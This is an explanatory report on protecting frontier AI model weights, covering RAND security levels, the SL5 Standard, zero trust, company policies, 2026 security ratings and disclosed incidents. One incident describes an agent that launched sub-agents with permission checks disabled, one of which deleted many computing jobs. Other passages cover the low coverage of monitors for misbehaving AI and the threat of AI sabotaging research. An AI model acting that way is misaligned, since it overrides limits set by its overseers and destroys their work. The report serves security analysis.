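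RAND's August 2026 study of secure data centres describes a more immediate option for models that have finished training. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, and uses mathematical proof to check critical components. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

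The SL5 Standard covers training and research as well. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the task force that May as a group of around 40 people. Its technical track has since grown to 100, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft of the standard, published in May 2026, covers only the measures that need years of preparation and presents them as additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls.

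Thiergart and colleagues put all development, training and internal use of the protected models on a network with no outside connections. The network may connect several sites, including offices, over links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. It contains "Weight Enclaves", which are smaller isolated areas for machines that need the weights. Each enclave is in one building and runs only tested and signed code. The last defence is a physical limit on outgoing data, meant to keep the weights in even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them.

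The standard's main use case is a company whose models carry out AI research. Such a company can tolerate the output limit more easily than a public service could, because the valuable work stays inside. To save bandwidth, the enclave can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out. The experiments run in confined environments outside the enclave, where the code doesn't need full human review.

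The draft doesn't set the bandwidth limits. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### Whether isolation brings back the perimeter

An isolated network recreates the perimeter that zero trust was meant to replace if being inside it is enough to gain access to the weights. It doesn't have to work that way. The NIST catalogue distinguishes controls on where information may travel from controls on who may access it. Isolation is the first kind, and a company can combine it with checks on every request.

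The SL5 Standard mostly follows zero-trust principles. Being on the isolated network doesn't give anyone access to an enclave. AI chips inside an enclave must authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the machines that host them. Critical operations on the weights require two people. RAND's SL5 also keeps the requirement to meet CISA's "Optimal" level of zero trust.

RAND's isolated room at SL3 is much closer to an old-fashioned perimeter, because its protection depends heavily on the guards at the door. Isolation complements zero trust if the checks continue inside, but otherwise replaces it.

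Isolating the network also makes some checks harder to run. A policy engine that uses outside reports of new attacks can't fetch them from inside an isolated network, so staff must bring them in. The SL5 Standard requires all outside data to be held in a separate area for screening first, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably detects data designed to corrupt a model.

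### What researchers give up

Much of the burden falls on daily work. RAND says that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) breaks all three interface rules because it gives full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rebuild these tools, work within an output cap or move to an isolated room. At SL4, the common machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they rely on so much outside code. A company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

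The SL5 Standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher can't try a line of code on the weights, look at the result and try another. Every program must be tested and signed before it runs. Training across several sites may become impossible, because any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging training updates daily on such media, but call the idea speculative.

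The controls also make systems less reliable. At SL5, RAND forbids staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a failed production system. It also rules out any way of recovering lost keys. This removes emergency "break glass" accounts, but a company that loses a key loses whatever the key protected. At SL4 and SL5, the measures that most harm productivity, collaboration and culture were the most controversial among RAND's experts.

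### Staff, buildings and money

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires a security team of at least 24 people, or 5 percent of staff at companies with more than 480 employees. SL4 requires about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of state-level attackers and some who can find important zero-days themselves. A company with 2,000 employees would already need 100 people at SL3, so a large developer may find it harder to hire people with the right experience for SL4 than to reach the headcount.

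There appears to be no credible published figure for the total cost to a company of any of these levels. RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, and that an SL4 company must spend a "nonnegligible portion of its annual budget" on security. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". That figure is for a joint public-private construction programme and doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres.

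Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, every 1 percent of computing capacity lost to encryption, checks or idle time costs about $85 million a year. A small slowdown could cost more than the security team's salaries.

Time may be scarcer than equipment. IAPS notes that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and companies are building at an unprecedented rate. New security features in chips take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach manufacturers while the designs can still be changed. IFP proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. It also points out that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a competitive disadvantage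 if its rivals do not.

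## Whether AI companies meet the standard

This competitive disadvantage gives every AI company a reason to promise less than RAND's upper levels ask for. The promises are also hard to compare, because "meeting the standard" can mean any of three things:

- The company follows zero trust. It checks every access on its merits, and an assessor could place it on CISA's scale.
- The company has the controls that RAND lists for a level. At SL3 these include CISA's "Advanced" stage, but also permitted interfaces, two independent security layers and much else.
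- The company would actually stop the class of attacker that defines the level.

RAND didn't write its benchmarks as a compliance regime, so there is no official way to score a company against them. A company could have every SL3 control on paper and still lose the weights through one misconfigured server, and a company that lacks several of the controls might still stop a crime syndicate. Checking every request flawlessly isn't enough either, because the company could still let 500 people read the weights. Anyone who rates a company "at SL3" should say whether they tested its request checks, its limits on who can read the weights, its SL3 controls or its ability to stop an attack, and how they tested them.

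A company's ability to stop real attackers is the hardest thing to test. The company can hire people to attack it, but even if each attack has a 25 percent chance of success, there is about a 6 percent chance that ten independent attacks will all fail. Hired testers also can't easily imitate an attack by a state.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic calls its current safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is on a separate scale from RAND's similarly named SL3. In its 2025 report on these safeguards, Anthropic described the security half as protecting the weights from non-state attackers, with measures such as limits on outgoing data and two-person authorisation.

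Anthropic's current rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy in force since July 8. The policy does not use the term "zero trust". It mentions RAND's levels only in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic keeps separate from its own plans. The table lists the parts of the policy that concern weight theft.

| When a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
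|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in designing new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research projects; central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls that hold even against insiders with maximal access, including the CEO |

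Anthropic thinks that the most dangerous models need something like SL4, but it will not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on.

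The argument has some force for theft. If a rival keeps a comparable model behind weaker defences, a state can steal that one, and Anthropic's extra spending does little to keep the state from getting the capability. But the argument fails when one company's model is well ahead, because there is only one place to steal it from. Anthropic has a separate commitment for that case. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment covers only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that is far ahead only in biology or hacking would not trigger it.

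Some of Anthropic's controls resemble zero trust, although the company doesn't call them that. In a non-binding list from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) planned to end permanent high-privilege access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to present a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The access would be temporary and carry the fewest permissions needed. This is close to CISA's "Advanced" stage, in which access is granted "by need and by session". The list also includes research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and decoys such as fake model weights, which nobody has a legitimate reason to open.

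### The insiders Anthropic excludes

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security measures have to stop. Its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic explains the change in the policy's changelog. Anthropic says the weapons threat it had in mind requires many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) is more likely than theft to cause that. The relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model don't significantly change the risk. The other threat, AI systems that sabotage the company's research from within, generally doesn't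 depend on theft.

Anthropic's explanation for leaving out theft by capable employees is most convincing when the thief keeps the weights. A thief who posts them online gives everyone the model without its safeguards, much as the leak of Meta's model did in 2023. The small number of employees capable of such a theft is also limited reassurance, because one theft is enough. Zero trust does little to stop these employees, so an assessor could find every access check working perfectly and still learn little about the risk they pose.

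### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

Of the three developers, OpenAI was the most explicit about zero trust. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed zero-trust principles among the security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. The framework defined the requirement as a group of controls instead of a RAND level. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

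The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. The company meant these recommendations for the whole field and warned that they would be less valuable if other developers didn't adopt them. All three companies thus made the strictest protection depend partly on what their rivals do.

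GovAI also counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on company policies of this kind. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for each signatory to set a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That minimum is closer to SL3 than to SL4, and it leaves companies a lot of room to decide which insiders to include.

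### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the story.

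EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also gives the rating as "at or just below" SL3, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below it. The difference matters less than it seems because RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company is below SL3 whether it lacks one SL3 control or a dozen. Without a list of the controls that the reviewers found in place or missing, readers can't tell how large the gap is. The rating also doesn't include a CISA level, so it doesn't measure zero trust specifically.

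Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at SL3, well below what it takes to stop a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, criticised the mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thought they could do much more and should be required to. Outsiders can't measure the mismatch because there are no good public figures for that spending, but Anthropic's own documents show a gap between the protection it recommends and the protection it promises.

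Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise score, because outside reviewers can read policies and talk to people but can't see whether an access check blocks an unauthorised request. Without that access, RAND could have rated security too low by missing good controls, or too high by crediting controls that sound good but don't work.

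The reply also does not refute the main finding, because Anthropic does not claim to stop state attackers. Anthropic may not claim to meet all of SL3 either. RAND's OC3, the class of attacker that SL3 should thwart, includes a single insider with real access to the company, whereas Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. Unless the two organisations are describing quite different people, one would expect roughly "just below SL3" from Anthropic's published policy, without any review.

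Evidence about actual attacks is limited. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company falls well short of copying its weights, so the case doesn't refute an SL3 rating. But it does raise a problem for RAND's scale, which in 2024 classed attackers by people, time and money. A team of three with a frontier model can probably do more than a team of three could then. If so, defences that once stopped OC3 attackers may no longer do so, and a company can fall to a lower security level even if its defences stay the same.

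### What the August Risk Report concedes

Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months, such as August's *Risk Report* (2026), on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. According to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers too. Anthropic can speak with authority only about itself, but the December ratings suggest the same of OpenAI.

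Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect. Its models are spreading across more computing providers, whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive each time Anthropic closes another way to misuse its models, for instance by verifying customers more strictly or making distillation harder.

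The report lists ten controls on the weights. Several are standard zero-trust measures: hardware keys, authorisation of each device, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and central monitoring for unusual behaviour. Hourly re-authentication falls short of the continuous validation at CISA's "Optimal" level, because a stolen session could stay usable for most of an hour, but it is far better than a login that lasts all day. Approved-software lists, two-party approval for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data help limit what an attacker can do after passing the login check.

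The remaining three controls depend on location. Anthropic segments its network, restricts where in the cloud it stores data, and rejects privileged operations that come from unapproved places. These controls are compatible with zero trust as long as location is only one of the conditions a request has to meet.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and did not show which six they applied to. The redactions are defensible, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker. But an exception for emergencies, for example, would make two-party approval a very different control, so without seeing the caveats, nobody outside the company can use the list of controls to assign Anthropic a RAND level.

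### The contractors' API key

The same report discloses that contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorized access to models. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used the key on models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the models available through it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which ran there without the filters that block dangerous biology.

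Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors could query the model, but ai.rud.is reports that they did not reach any weights or customer data, and that their requests went through the vendors' environment instead of the production API.

The public accounts don't explain the flaw, so identifying the missing check is partly guesswork, but the best candidate is least privilege. The contractors had legitimate access to the platform, and the key may well have been valid, but it opened models that their tasks didn't require. Under NIST's tenets, access to one resource doesn't carry over to another, and a policy engine that checked whether a labelling job needed Mythos Preview should have denied access. Tying the key to a particular device or program would also have helped. An expiry date might not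 have helped if the contractors could have exploited the flaw again to get a new key.

Detection failed as well. Ninety minutes is a quick response, but Anthropic's monitoring had missed several weeks of use before an outsider spoke up.

A second failure on the same platforms suggests a broader cause. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from vendors who collect human feedback ran without the blocking biological filters. According to ai.rud.is, this traffic involved roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, and about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. Anthropic now says, according to The Next Web, that its February assessment "did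 not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A content filter isn't an access check, but Anthropic removed a safeguard from a whole stream of requests because of where they came from, which is the error zero trust is meant to prevent.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New blocking controls would very likely prevent a repeat, though the monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

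Coverage is thin elsewhere too. One of Anthropic's automated monitors examines 25 percent of the consequential actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. Anthropic is therefore far from its own goal of "eyes on everything" in AI development. These monitors look for misbehaving AI, however, so the figures don't measure how closely Anthropic watches access to the weights.

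### Staff at cloud providers

AI developers do much of their computing in other companies' data centres, where the owner's staff have physical access to the machines. In late 2025, participants in an online forum disputed whether Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment covers theft by those staff. If they count as insiders, the commitment excludes the sophisticated ones. If they don't, a cloud company executive who orders staff to copy a customer's model is committing corporate espionage, which ASL-3 should stop.

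The policy at the time supported the second reading. It treated suppliers separately from Anthropic's own workforce, and it required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. On that reading, Anthropic took on a very demanding task, because cloud providers have physical access to their own machines and know them deeply, and some of them build competing models. Confidential computing would help only in part, because commercial designs don't cover physical attacks.

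Version 3.4 doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic no longer lists required controls for future safety levels, and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers it should address. A strong argument would have to cover the provider's staff, however they are classified.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outside reviewers have so far examined how Anthropic's models behave more closely than how the company protects them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of the August report on misaligned AI in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review did not cover weight security and relied only on the report itself. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their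 conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, though its governing trust can also request one. The company separately commissions a roughly annual audit of whether it followed its own procedures, but the audit does not assess whether those procedures were effective. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object if the public version misled readers.

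This leaves readers relying on Anthropic's candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, even the sympathetic commentator thezvi called the August report moderately good news only on the presumption that the company had not silently left out the worst. A reviewer with full access could test the access checks, read the six redacted caveats and publish which SL3 controls are missing without describing how to exploit the gaps.

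Such a review still could not rule out that someone has already taken the weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and a state that stole them would have good reason to keep it secret.
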